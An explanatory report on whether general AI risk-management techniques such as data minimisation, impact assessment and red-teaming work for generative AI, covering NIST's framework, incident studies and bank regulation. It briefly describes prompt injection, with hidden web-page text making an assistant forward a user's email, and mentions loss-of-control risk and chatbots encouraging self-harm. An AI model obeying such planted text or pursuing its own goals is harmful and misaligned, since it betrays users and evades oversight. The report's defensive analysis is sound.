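# Applying general AI risk-management techniques to generative AI: data minimisation, impact assessments and red-teaming

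## What do general AI risk frameworks ask for, and how does generative AI differ?

A general AI risk framework is a procedure for finding, measuring and reducing the risks of any AI system. The best-known American one is the *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for voluntary use on 26 January 2023. Businesses and governments were then using mostly predictive AI, which returns a score, a class or a recommendation for a set task, such as estimating how likely a loan applicant is to default or flagging card payments that look fraudulent. Generative AI instead produces new text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. NIST drafted the framework over 18 months with contributions from more than 240 organisations, almost entirely before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and brought generative AI to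 a mass public.

In 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research and advocacy group, told NIST that the risks of generative AI extend those already known from other AI, and that much the same techniques would work against them. This report examines data minimisation, impact assessment and red-teaming. The two parts of EPIC's position, called the extension claim here, don't have to be true together. A harm may be familiar, such as a false statement that damages someone's reputation, while the usual remedy does little against it because it relies on a feature the new system lacks.

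### Risk and the four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the agency's supplement on generative AI, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. It does not specify how to combine the two, but the simplest way is to multiply them. Suppose a lender receives 50,000 applications a year and its scoring model wrongly rejects 2% of them. A thousand people lose a loan they would have repaid, and if each pays $500 more to borrow elsewhere, the expected harm is $500,000 a year. If the lender also faces a 1% chance each year of a data leak that would cost its applicants $50 million, the expected harm from the leak is also $500,000 a year. Few boards would treat these two risks alike, which is a reason to record probability and magnitude as well as their product.

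The AI RMF's core has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The lender's scoring model illustrates each one.

Under the govern function, the lender names a manager responsible for the model, decides how much error to tolerate and who may switch the model off, and keeps records. This function applies at every stage, while the other three apply to a particular system at a particular point in its life.

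Mapping means writing down the model's purpose, the people it affects, the data it uses and the laws that apply. The entry for purpose might read "consumer loans of up to $20,000". American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for refusing them, so mapping would show early that a model whose scores nobody can explain is a legal risk, even if the scores are accurate.

Measuring means assigning numbers, or at least grades, to what the mapping identified. The lender compares predicted defaults with actual ones and checks whether the model makes more mistakes about some groups of applicants than others. The lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but each loan it makes has a definite outcome, which it learns within a few years.

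Managing risk means acting on the results. The lender can retrain the model, drop a variable, send borderline cases to a human underwriter or withdraw the model. It then has to keep monitoring the model, because applicants and the economy change. NIST lists shifting data as one way AI differs from ordinary software, since changes in the data can alter a system's behaviour in ways that are hard to understand.

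NIST meant its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) to be "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". It lists the qualities of a trustworthy system (among them validity, safety, security, transparency, privacy and the management of harmful bias) and lets each organisation decide how much of each it needs. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence in the international standard ISO 23894, which sets out techniques to identify, analyse, evaluate and treat AI risks. The paper groups the AI RMF with other voluntary guidance, such as Singapore's, and not with binding law such as the EU AI Act.

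### Profiles, the pending revision and a change of name

Users need to adapt a framework this general before they can apply it. NIST calls an adapted version a profile. A profile implements the framework's functions for one setting, application or technology, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. A lender, for example, could write a profile for consumer credit. NIST reports that it published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

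The 2024 supplement is also a profile, usually called the Generative AI Profile. NIST wrote it under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but NIST still offers the document. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens and suggests actions against them under the same four functions. NIST therefore kept its procedure and added to the contents, roughly in line with the extension claim, but this choice of format is not evidence that the suggested actions work. NIST also limited the list to risks that had some empirical evidence behind them in 2024, leaving out speculative ones that more advanced systems might bring.

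The AI RMF is under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 NIST's site still carried a notice that a revised version was in progress, and NIST does not appear to have published one since. The removals would change the subjects the framework covers but not its four functions. They could still affect generative AI more than credit scoring, because generative models are prone to producing false content and the revised text would give organisations fewer reminders to check for it.

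American government documents from late 2026 also use a new term for AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence*, gives its number as 14434. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in reports, websites, policy documents and other texts that are not statutes. Agencies need not rewrite existing regulations and contracts. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition.

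Until Congress adopts a new definition, "superintelligence" covers the same systems in federal use that "AI" did. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition, which refers to the existing definition of AI in federal law as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. A credit-scoring model fits this definition. Accordingly, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a bank regulator, has given its examiners a framework for banks' use of "Super Intelligence (SI)" that lists credit decisions first among the uses it covers. Researchers and AI companies, however, usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

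Terminology is mixed for now. NIST's general page on AI, first published in 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*, but it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. A companion document on cybersecurity, produced by NIST's NCCoE, is now called the *Cyber SI Profile*. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

### A chatbot beside a credit model

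NIST's 2023 definition of an AI system gives "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" as examples of outputs. Because "such as" introduces the list, outputs can also include essays and pictures. The OECD, whose 2019 recommendation NIST had adapted for its definition, nevertheless added "content" to its own list in November 2023.

A chatbot illustrates the difference between a prediction and content. Its large language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. NIST traces confabulation, the confident presentation of false content, to this design. A model that imitates the statistical patterns of its training data will often produce true sentences, but the procedure does not guarantee that any given sentence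 is true.

The range of possible outputs is therefore enormous. Common American credit scores run from 300 to 850, which gives 551 possible scores, and a lender can study what happens to applicants at each one. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible replies of 100 tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish that the model would never produce, but the sensible ones are still far too many to list, and several quite different replies to one question may be equally good. For most replies, no later event shows whether the reply was good, whereas a lender can see whether a loan was repaid. This makes the measure function much harder to carry out.

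Mapping is also difficult because a chatbot has no fixed purpose. It usually runs on a general-purpose model, which is trained on broad data and has many possible uses that its developer did not specify. One person might ask it in an afternoon for a cover letter, an opinion on a rash and help with a tenancy dispute. The Generative AI Profile describes some risks as known but difficult to estimate, given the wide range of people involved, uses, inputs and outputs. Both parts of NIST's definition of risk are then uncertain, because the probability of harm depends on what people ask and its magnitude depends on what they do with the answer.

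The two systems also learn from different material. A lender trains its model on a table of past loans whose columns it chose. Developers of generative models train them on text and images gathered in bulk from the web, including names, addresses, opinions and photographs of people who never dealt with the developer. Few outsiders can see what this data contains. NIST says this lack of visibility and the immature state of AI measurement are among the reasons generative AI's risks are hard to estimate.

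A lender that builds its own scoring model is both developer and deployer, and its staff are the users. With a chatbot, different parties usually hold these roles. For example, one company trains the model, another builds it into a health app, and a member of the public uses the app. The developer knows little about the app's patients, and the app's maker cannot inspect the training data. If the app gives dangerous advice, it may be unclear which of them should have prevented it. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying responsibilities across developers, deployers and users as future work.

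Finally, a loan applicant uses the scoring model only once or twice, through a form, but anyone can question a public chatbot as often as they like, and some people deliberately try to make it produce output it shouldn't. NIST attributes many generative AI risks to human behaviour, including abuse, misuse and unsafe repurposing, rather than to faults in the model.

Some of these contrasts are sharper than others. Long supply chains and use at scale predate generative AI, since American credit bureaus and scoring companies have supplied scores to thousands of lenders for decades. NIST warns of "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on one model and so fail together, and its examples are employment and lending. A bank could also use a language model for prediction, by having it rate each loan application from one to ten. The model would then have a stated purpose, and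 the bank could later check its answers. The chatbot differs most clearly from the credit model in its open-ended output and lack of a fixed purpose, and both depend at least partly on how somebody deploys the model.

### Where the three practices come from

All three practices are older than generative AI, and each fits into the AI RMF. Impact assessment belongs mainly to mapping and red-teaming to measuring, while data minimisation helps manage risk by leaving less data to misuse or leak.

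Data minimisation means limiting the collection, use, disclosure and retention of personal data to what a stated purpose needs. It comes from data protection law. Under the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, personal data should be relevant to the purposes of their use, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, made minimisation a binding duty. A lender can check each item on its application form against the purpose of judging a loan. It can keep income and repayment history, remove religion, and delete the files of refused applicants once the time for complaints has passed. If the purpose is to train a model that can discuss anything, it is hard to say which data are unnecessary.

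An impact assessment is a documented judgement of whom a system could harm, how badly and how likely, with measures to reduce the harm. The US Congress made the method familiar with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. Privacy regulators adapted it in the 1990s, and the GDPR now requires such an assessment for high-risk processing of personal data. Irigoyen and colleagues describe the assessment Canada has had for automated decisions since 2019. Staff must answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation before they can launch a federal project that automates decisions about people. The answers place the system on one of four levels. The highest level, which includes some immigration and parole decisions, requires outside peer review and a human override. The method assumes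 that assessors know how a system will be used and therefore whom it could affect, as they do with a dam or a parole system.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or produce harmful output. The name comes from American military exercises of the Cold War, in which a red team played the Soviet side. Computer security specialists adopted the practice, trying to break into their clients' networks. The method depends on testers being able to recognise a failure. They have clearly found one if they reach the payroll database or get a credit model to approve a loan for an applicant with an invented employer. With a chatbot, the same reply can be a failure in one conversation and good service in another. The lethal dose of a common painkiller is ordinary information for a nurse but may be dangerous to someone in despair, and testers often cannot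 tell from the words alone which of them is asking.

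## Are the harms of generative AI extensions of known AI risks?

EPIC argued twice in 2024 that the harms of generative AI are extensions of known AI risks, in two filings to NIST that are both titled *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024). In February, it responded to a general request for information and concluded that the risks of generative AI did not require "an entirely new framework". In June, it commented on a draft of the Generative AI Profile and concluded that they did not require "entirely new forms of risk mitigation". The June conclusion is stronger, because NIST could keep its framework's four functions and still need new techniques within them.

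### EPIC's argument

Neither filing sets the argument out formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. The harms of generative AI are of known types: error, bias, loss of privacy and weak security.
2. They have the same causes as the harms of older AI, chiefly flawed training data and people's misplaced trust in what a system tells them.
3. Impact assessment, accuracy testing, red-teaming and data minimisation act on those causes.
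4. These techniques will therefore work on generative AI too.

Two cases EPIC cites show that a harm from generative AI can resemble a known AI harm but be harder to find and correct. An algorithm in Michigan wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud. In 2023 ChatGPT put a law professor on a list of legal scholars who had sexually harassed someone, although nobody had made such an allegation. Both are false accusations by software that many people would believe. But the Michigan agency knew whom it had accused, so it could check a sample of the accusations against its files and withdraw the wrong ones. OpenAI had no list of the people ChatGPT might make false claims about, and the professor might never have learned of the accusation because it appeared in someone else's conversation.

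EPIC argues that every automated system, from a simple algorithm to a large generative model, risks inaccuracy and bias from its training data and inputs. It also says the AI RMF's warning, that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings, applies to generative AI. An employer can trust a hiring score too much, and a patient can do the same with a chatbot's advice about two medicines.

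Confabulation fits this account badly. EPIC writes that its risks "fundamentally stem from the data used to train AI systems", but earlier in the same filing it attributes the problem to the way models string words together by probability, as does NIST. If bad data were the main cause, developers could largely cure confabulation by cleaning their data. If the prediction procedure is the cause, a model trained only on true sentences can still combine them into a false one. After training on thousands of real judgments, for example, it can produce a plausible case name, court and year for a case that never existed. Cleaner data would reduce the errors a model copies from its training data, but would do much less to prevent new errors like this.

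EPIC offers little evidence that the techniques work. For impact assessments, accuracy tests and red-teaming, it cites the AI RMF and NIST's accompanying playbook, which recommend them. It claims only that "many" of the same techniques apply to generative AI, and it wants stronger safeguards against confabulation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people). It considers data minimisation during development especially important.

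### Two ways to sort a harm

EPIC welcomed the detail in NIST's draft profile but objected to its structure. The AI RMF already sorted risks by whom they harm, by which qualities of trustworthy AI they threaten, and by its four functions. The draft added a list of twelve risks without explaining how it related to these three schemes. EPIC feared that the profile would become "a parallel risk management framework" and weaken protections in the AI RMF. For example, a company that uses a chatbot to screen job applicants might work through the generative AI list and skip the checks that apply to any hiring software.

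NIST partly addressed this in the final version, which names the relevant qualities of trustworthy AI under each risk. A footnote also suggests three broader groups: technical faults, misuse, and effects on society. NIST kept the list of twelve risks.

EPIC wanted NIST to classify the risks using existing typologies. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove divide privacy harms into physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini's taxonomy of algorithmic harms covers lost opportunities (for example, in hiring, housing or insurance), economic loss and social stigmatisation. The false accusation of the law professor is a reputational harm in the first typology and probably a form of stigmatisation in the second.

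Typologies that classify harms by what happens to the victim make almost any technology look continuous with its predecessors. For example, a forged cheque and a cloned voice can both be used to empty a bank account, so both cause economic harm, but checking signatures does not protect against the cloned voice. These typologies are useful for deciding whom to protect and how to compensate them, but much less useful for choosing a safeguard.

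This difference underlies EPIC's proposal to merge confabulation with what NIST calls information integrity, which includes deliberate disinformation. EPIC reasoned that readers misled by false content suffer much the same harm in both cases, though it acknowledged that the process and the responsibility may differ. In *Comments on NIST’s Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in Oxford, instead wanted categories that would help people choose mitigations. One of their groupings, based on who contributes to the harm, links confabulation to well-meaning users and information integrity to malicious ones. NIST kept the two risks separate, which seems the better choice for a framework meant to guide action, since warnings about a model's uncertainty may help an honest reader but will not stop a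 propagandist.

EPIC also conceded, at the end of its June filing, that generative AI "imposes new risks beyond those outlined in the AI RMF" as well as worsening known ones. It asked NIST to add one such risk, the damage that large volumes of synthetic content do to the web and to later models trained on it. The claim that the harms extend known risks therefore applies to most of them, and the disagreement is over how many are new and how serious those are.

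### NIST's twelve risks

NIST describes its twelve risks as "unique to or exacerbated by" generative AI but does not say which are unique and which are exacerbated. The table below gives this report's own classification, based on a comparison with predictive AI and the systems around it, such as recommendation feeds. "Older counterpart" means that earlier AI caused the same harm in much the same way. "Greatly enlarged" means that the harm existed but generative AI makes it much cheaper to cause, more common or wider in reach.

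| Risk | Placing | Reason | Disputable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities | No close counterpart | A credit model or recommendation feed cannot explain how to make a weapon | Yes: search engines already led people to much of this information |
| Confabulation | Greatly enlarged | Earlier systems also gave wrong answers that people believed, but only within a set task | Yes: a score cannot invent a source to support itself |
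| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Greatly enlarged | Recommendation feeds spread such content, while generative models also write it on request | Yes: a chatbot that encourages one person's self-harm over many conversations may be new |
| Data privacy | Older counterpart | Earlier AI also leaked personal data, reused it without consent and inferred sensitive facts | Yes: a generative model can recite passages of its training data to a stranger |
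| Environmental impacts | Greatly enlarged | Generation uses more energy than classification, but the resources are the same | No |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Older counterpart | Hiring and lending systems already disadvantaged some groups, and many firms shared one model | No |
| Human-AI configuration | Older counterpart | People already trusted automated systems too much or too little | Yes: emotional attachment to a chatbot has little precedent in scoring systems |
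| Information integrity | Greatly enlarged | Feeds already spread falsehoods, and convincing ones are now cheap to make | Yes: distribution may limit disinformation more than production does |
| Information security | Greatly enlarged | Software already had flaws and attackers had tools, but models help find and exploit the flaws | Yes: hidden instructions in a web page can redirect a chatbot, which has no close match in a scoring model |
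| Intellectual property | No close counterpart | A score does not reproduce a novel or an illustrator's style | Yes: unauthorised copying is an old harm outside AI |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | No close counterpart | Predictive AI does not make sexual images of real people | Yes: abusers edited photographs long before |
| Value chain and component integration | Older counterpart | Companies have long bought data and software they could not fully inspect | No, although Murray and colleagues call it a driver of other risks |

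Four of the twelve risks have an older counterpart, five are greatly enlarged versions of older risks, and three have no close counterpart. This gives EPIC reasonable support, since nine of the twelve continue something familiar. But nine of the placings are open to dispute, largely because the headings cover several things. "Human-AI configuration", for example, includes both a doctor who ignores a useful system and a lonely person who falls in love with one. Murray and colleagues complained about this heading in particular and asked NIST to define its risks more narrowly. They also objected that the draft mixed risks with missing safeguards. For example, the draft's information security heading covered both a model that helps hackers and a developer's failure to protect the model from theft.

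The answer also depends on the baseline. If the comparison included photo editing, search engines and file-sharing as well as AI, the three risks without a close counterpart would probably move into the "greatly enlarged" group. The claim of continuity would then be easier to defend but less useful to EPIC, because the established remedies for those harms come from outside general AI risk frameworks. They include copyright licences, the removal of abusive images and controls on who can buy dangerous pathogens.

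Some harms are also classified using old evidence. In 2024, NIST cited research finding that language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. That finding applied to the models of the time, and NIST called for continued assessment.

### The case for novelty

Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023) that generative AI differs from earlier AI in two ways, its lack of a fixed context and the scale on which people use it. Both differences make it hard to apply rules based on intended purpose, such as those in the EU's first draft of the AI Act. Under such rules, the maker states what a system is for, and that purpose determines the system's risk class and therefore the maker's duties. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants knows that the software is in a high-risk class, but the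 maker of a general chatbot cannot state a single purpose that determines its risk class.

Rare failures matter more when a system is widely used. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply once in a million conversations. A clinic's chatbot with 20,000 conversations a year would give one about every 50 years, and the clinic would probably never notice the fault. A public chatbot with a billion conversations a day would give a thousand dangerous replies daily. A test with 10,000 prompts would most likely find no dangerous replies in either system.

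The argument from context seems stronger than the one from scale, since older AI was already in wide use. But the context is unfixed mainly for the model itself and for general chatbots. If a hospital uses the same model only to summarise patient notes, the purpose is fixed, and an assessor can again ask who might suffer if a summary is wrong. Neither argument shows that the harms are new. A framework could list every type of harm in advance and still fail because nobody can say which of them a given model will cause.

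GovAI's comments put more weight on new harms. Murray and colleagues proposed adding six risks to NIST's list: job losses from automation, persuasion and deception, accidents, collective failure, loss of control and election interference. Some of these are familiar. Collective failure, for example, closely resembles the algorithmic monocultures that NIST warns of in employment and lending. Loss of control is different, because it involves a highly autonomous system that people can no longer meaningfully direct and that might then pursue goals of its own, which a credit model cannot do.

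None of the six became a separate heading in the final profile, though NIST covers parts of several under other names. Its decision to leave out speculative risks explains some of the gap. That decision also favours the claim that generative AI's harms are extensions of known risks, because a list limited to harms with evidence behind them in mid-2024 will tend to contain the familiar ones. Such a list provides little information about systems that became common later, such as agents, which are generative models that can use tools to act on their own. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records failures of agents and requires contributors to classify the mechanism behind each one, a detail that general incident databases make optional or omit.

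GovAI also wanted different techniques, including capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer would pause development or release. A lender has little use for such a threshold, because a credit model does not pose new kinds of threat as it becomes more accurate. The draft profile already mentioned minimum thresholds for approving a release, and GovAI asked NIST to make them more prominent. Many of the practices GovAI recommended would be new to much of AI risk management, but it noted that they were standard in other industries.

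Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, also adapted the AI RMF. Their profile for general-purpose models (version 1.1, 2025) keeps the four functions but assigns more of the work to the developers of the underlying model where they know more about its risks than the companies that build products on it. EPIC could cite the profile as support for keeping the framework. The profile also suggests that a framework written for one organisation with one system needs substantial additions before it fits a general-purpose model.

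*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also supports the case for continuity. It finds that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, and that many recorded harms involve single-purpose systems. Policies that focus on the most powerful models would miss those harms. This is a good reason to keep using general frameworks, but it does not show that they are enough for generative AI, because a weak correlation across past incidents does not rule out a few new and severe harms from the most capable systems.

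### What incident records show

Public databases of AI incidents allow a partial test of both positions. The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects reports of alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), it held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, drawn from 5,499 reports. Several taxonomies exist for classifying these incidents, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that in practice none covers the full database. Researchers therefore usually have to classify incidents themselves to find out how common each type of harm is.

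Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents. They combined the AI Incident Database (AIID) with a similar collection called AIAAIC and manually removed every incident in which generative AI was not at fault. They left out the OECD's incident monitor because it selects incidents automatically and defines them more broadly. Two of the researchers trained together on a random tenth of the sample, coded the rest separately and met regularly to resolve all disagreements. For each incident, they recorded the type of output, up to two harms, up to two groups of victims and every technical or human failure that contributed.

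In *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li and Bickersteth (2025) illustrate their coding with the case of a Colorado lawyer who filed a motion citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They record two failures, the model's confabulation and the lawyer's improper use of it. The harms are to reputation and civil rights, and the victims are the lawyer and the client. When the coders could not tell whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst plausible case, so the results include some harms that may not have occurred. For instance, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, the coders assumed that the decision was wrong.

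| Category of harm | Times coded | Per 100 incidents | Most common harm within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | 36 | Impersonation or identity theft (108) |
| Political and economic | 106 | 21 | Political manipulation or interference (95) |
| Misinformation | 84 | 17 | Spreading false beliefs (68) |
| Societal and cultural | 80 | 16 | Swamping places meant for human work (26) |
| Reputational | 80 | 16 | Loss of confidence or trust (58) |
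| Representation and toxicity | 71 | 14 | Toxic content (48) |
| Psychological | 69 | 14 | Sexualisation (46) |
| Financial and business | 62 | 12 | Lost money or earnings (52) |
| Privacy and security | 47 | 9 | Exclusion and cyberattacks (11 each) |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | 3 | Erosion of due process (13) |
| Physical | 9 | 2 | Loss of life (5) |
| Environmental | 2 | Under 1 | Pollution and energy use (1 each) |

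The totals exceed 499 because an incident could have two harms.

Li and colleagues' findings support EPIC's claim that the harms are of known types fairly well. Of the 41 kinds of harm they used to describe the incidents, only one was missing from the earlier literature they had reviewed. They call it "overburdening ecosystems", and it covers cases such as the magazines that stopped taking online submissions because machine-written stories had overwhelmed their editors. However, one of the taxonomies they started from was already about generative AI, so the comparison somewhat favours EPIC's claim.

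However, the mix of harms looks quite different from the one that general frameworks were written to address. Lost opportunities are listed first in Buolamwini's taxonomy and are the standard worry about scoring systems, but the coders recorded only one in this sample, along with one lost benefit or entitlement. They recorded stereotyping 12 times, and impersonation, political manipulation and sexualisation a combined 249 times, or 31% of all the harms coded. Some of the gap may be due to uneven reporting, because a fake video of a politician makes the news, while an applicant whom a language model rejects may never find out.

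The incidents give less support to the claim about shared causes. Faulty data collection and poor data quality appear 111 times, so they contributed to at most 22% of incidents. Misplaced trust is harder to count. The nearest codes are confabulation, which appears 56 times, and improper use, meaning relying on a model for professional work without checking it properly, which appears 23 times. Even if none of these codes overlapped, together they would account for 38% of incidents. Malicious use alone contributed to 198 incidents, or 40%. The coders recorded the failures closest to the harm, so training data may have played a more distant part in many of these cases. But someone who uses a model to commit fraud doesn't misunderstand it or suffer from its errors, because it does what they want.

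In its June filing, EPIC calls scams, blackmail and extortion some of the oldest and most common abuses of generative AI, and criticises NIST's draft for barely mentioning them. But EPIC's general argument is still based mainly on data and trust.

Malicious use also changes who is harmed. Most incidents harmed people who were not using the system, such as the subject of a fake sexual image or a company that paid an impostor. In the preprint of their study, Li and colleagues contrast this with Velázquez and colleagues' earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI. Most incidents in that analysis harmed the person directly interacting with the system, and most were not malicious. Autonomy harms were the most common type in both studies.

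This contrast is the best evidence in the incident data that generative AI is different, but it calls for some caution because Velázquez and colleagues classified their incidents with language models, whereas Li and colleagues did it by hand. The two studies may also define "autonomy" or "interacting" differently. A rejected loan applicant, for example, could count either as a user of a credit model or as someone it was used on. Hutiri and colleagues' small study of speech generators supports the contrast, since it also found that most harms fell on people other than the user.

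All of these figures describe what people reported, and nobody knows how far that differs from what happened. Li and colleagues expect the databases to contain too many sensational events, such as deepfakes of famous people, and too few harms that build up slowly or that companies find in their own tests. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, also warns that private and gradual harms are under-represented. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) concludes that, because so much goes unreported, a database count is usually a reasonable lower bound for a type of harm. Such counts can show that impersonation with generative AI is a real problem, but not that it is more common than over-reliance, which rarely produces a single event that anyone would report. *The Agent Incident Registry* points out that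 NASA, which runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation, similarly does not claim that the reports reveal how often incidents happen or whether they are increasing.

*Seeking Human Security Consensus* (He, Li and colleagues, January 2026) uses a larger collection of 1,126 generative AI incidents, drawn from news reports, regulators, research papers and the same two databases. Four researchers coded the descriptions line by line and merged the resulting 31 concepts into 12 categories. They had set aside a quarter of the incidents to check the result, and all of these fitted an existing category. This suggests that reported harms from generative AI form a fairly stable set. The study can't show whether the set is the same for older AI, because the researchers excluded incidents that involved only predictive systems.

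### A familiar harm and a technique that works

Whether a harm is familiar is a poor guide to whether an established technique will reduce it. Hiring discrimination is a familiar harm to which an established technique still applies. If an employer uses a language model to rank applications, an auditor can submit the same application under different names and compare the rankings. Auditors could test older hiring software the same way, and the method still works because the task is fixed and the output is a ranking.

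Sexual images made without the subject's consent are also a familiar harm, but the techniques can do much less about them. EPIC recommends impact assessments, continued testing and disclosure of incidents to counter malicious use. These can improve the products of a company willing to carry them out. However, in the cases where Li and colleagues could identify the software behind such images, it was built on an openly available model. Someone who runs a copy at home does not have to assess or test anything. Collecting less personal data for training would not help much either, because the abuser supplies the victim's photograph.

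Existing techniques can also work on new harms. For example, hidden text in a web page may make an AI assistant forward its user's email. Predictive AI had no close equivalent of this attack, but a security tester can plant such text and check whether the email arrives. The test has a clear result and resembles what red teams already do.

The benchmark that He and colleagues built from their incidents gives a rough indication that familiar harms are not always the best controlled. They tested six language models released in 2025 or earlier and scored the replies from 0 to 10. The models averaged 8.1 on explicit and severe dangers, such as encouraging suicide, but 7.4 on fairness, reliability and social trust, where the older AI literature is most useful. The difference is small, and the two sets of questions may not be equally hard. Two models, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek v3, account for most of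 the difference, and Claude Opus 4 showed the reverse pattern.

Who can intervene, and at what point, seems to matter more. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes three cases of harm to children in which the decisive control differed. In one, it was the limits on what the generative system would produce, which its developer can test directly. In another, it was the design of the interaction, and a test that judges one output at a time could not have detected the problem. In the remaining case, the institution that deployed the system held the decisive control, much as a lender does with a credit model.

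## Have regulators treated generative AI as covered by their existing rules?

American regulators have supervised banks' credit models for decades, but in April 2026 three agencies left generative AI out of their revised guidance on models. In November, one of the three told its examiners to treat generative AI as a source of risks that banks already manage. The European Union kept its rules for particular uses of AI and added a chapter on general-purpose models. Singapore widened its existing guidance.

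### How banks manage model risk

Model risk is the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output, either because the model is wrong or because a sound model is used for the wrong job. The OCC issued guidance on examining credit scoring models in 1997. In 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued broader guidance that shaped banks' practice for 15 years. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance but kept its main activities of inventory, validation and monitoring.

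An inventory is a record of the models a bank uses or is developing. The entry for a credit model might list its owner, purpose, data and known limits.

Validation tests whether a model performs as expected, usually before its first use. Reviewers examine the design and the data, then compare the model's outputs with real outcomes. If a model predicts that about 400 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 700 do, the bank has reason to adjust or rebuild it. Reviewers can run this comparison before launch on past loans that the developers kept out of the training data. They need enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

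Monitoring repeats such checks after launch. Banks give most attention to their most material models. A model's materiality depends on how much business relies on it and what it is for. A model that sets interest rates on $5 billion of loans deserves more scrutiny than one that forecasts visits to branches.

All of this suits a model with a stated purpose and an outcome to check, which a general chatbot mostly lacks.

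### The April exclusion

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the revised guidance on 17 April 2026. In *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the law firm Orrick finds it shorter and less prescriptive than the 2011 text. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, whereas the old threshold was $1 billion. They also place less weight on whether validators and developers report to different managers. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices.

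A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC's bulletin to banks, *Model Risk Management* (2026), says this is because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote adds that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Banks therefore still have a duty to manage these systems, but the guidance no longer gives them a procedure for doing so.

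The agencies cited the pace of change, not the kind of harm, as their reason for excluding generative AI. They did not report that banks had tried and failed to validate language models, so the exclusion is only weak evidence against the claim that existing risk-management techniques extend to generative AI. Still, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, three experienced regulators were not ready to explain how their established procedure would apply to the technology.

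The exclusion also has an odd effect because it depends on the technology rather than the use. If a bank uses a language model to rate loan applications, the guidance does not cover the model, even though the bank can validate it like an ordinary credit model. The footnote changes less for a chatbot. The agencies define a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", and an answer about overdraft fees is hardly an estimate, even though the software computes probabilities to produce it.

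Banks had disagreed about the 2011 guidance before the agencies replaced it. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, told the White House that the guidance was still an effective foundation, even for banks adopting AI, but needed clarifying (CBA, 2025). The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, called it ill-suited to modern AI systems, according to *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. The institute wanted the guidance repealed. According to Risk.net's page *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC)*, banks' own heads of model risk did not want it repealed because they wanted consistent supervision and audit.

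*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, makes a different complaint about the April text. It accepts that the old framework did not fit language models but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. Its writer expects examiners to keep asking how banks test and challenge these systems. The article is most persuasive on agents that use one another's output as input. The 2011 guidance gave each model an owner and a validator, but an error that passes through four agents may have no obvious owner.

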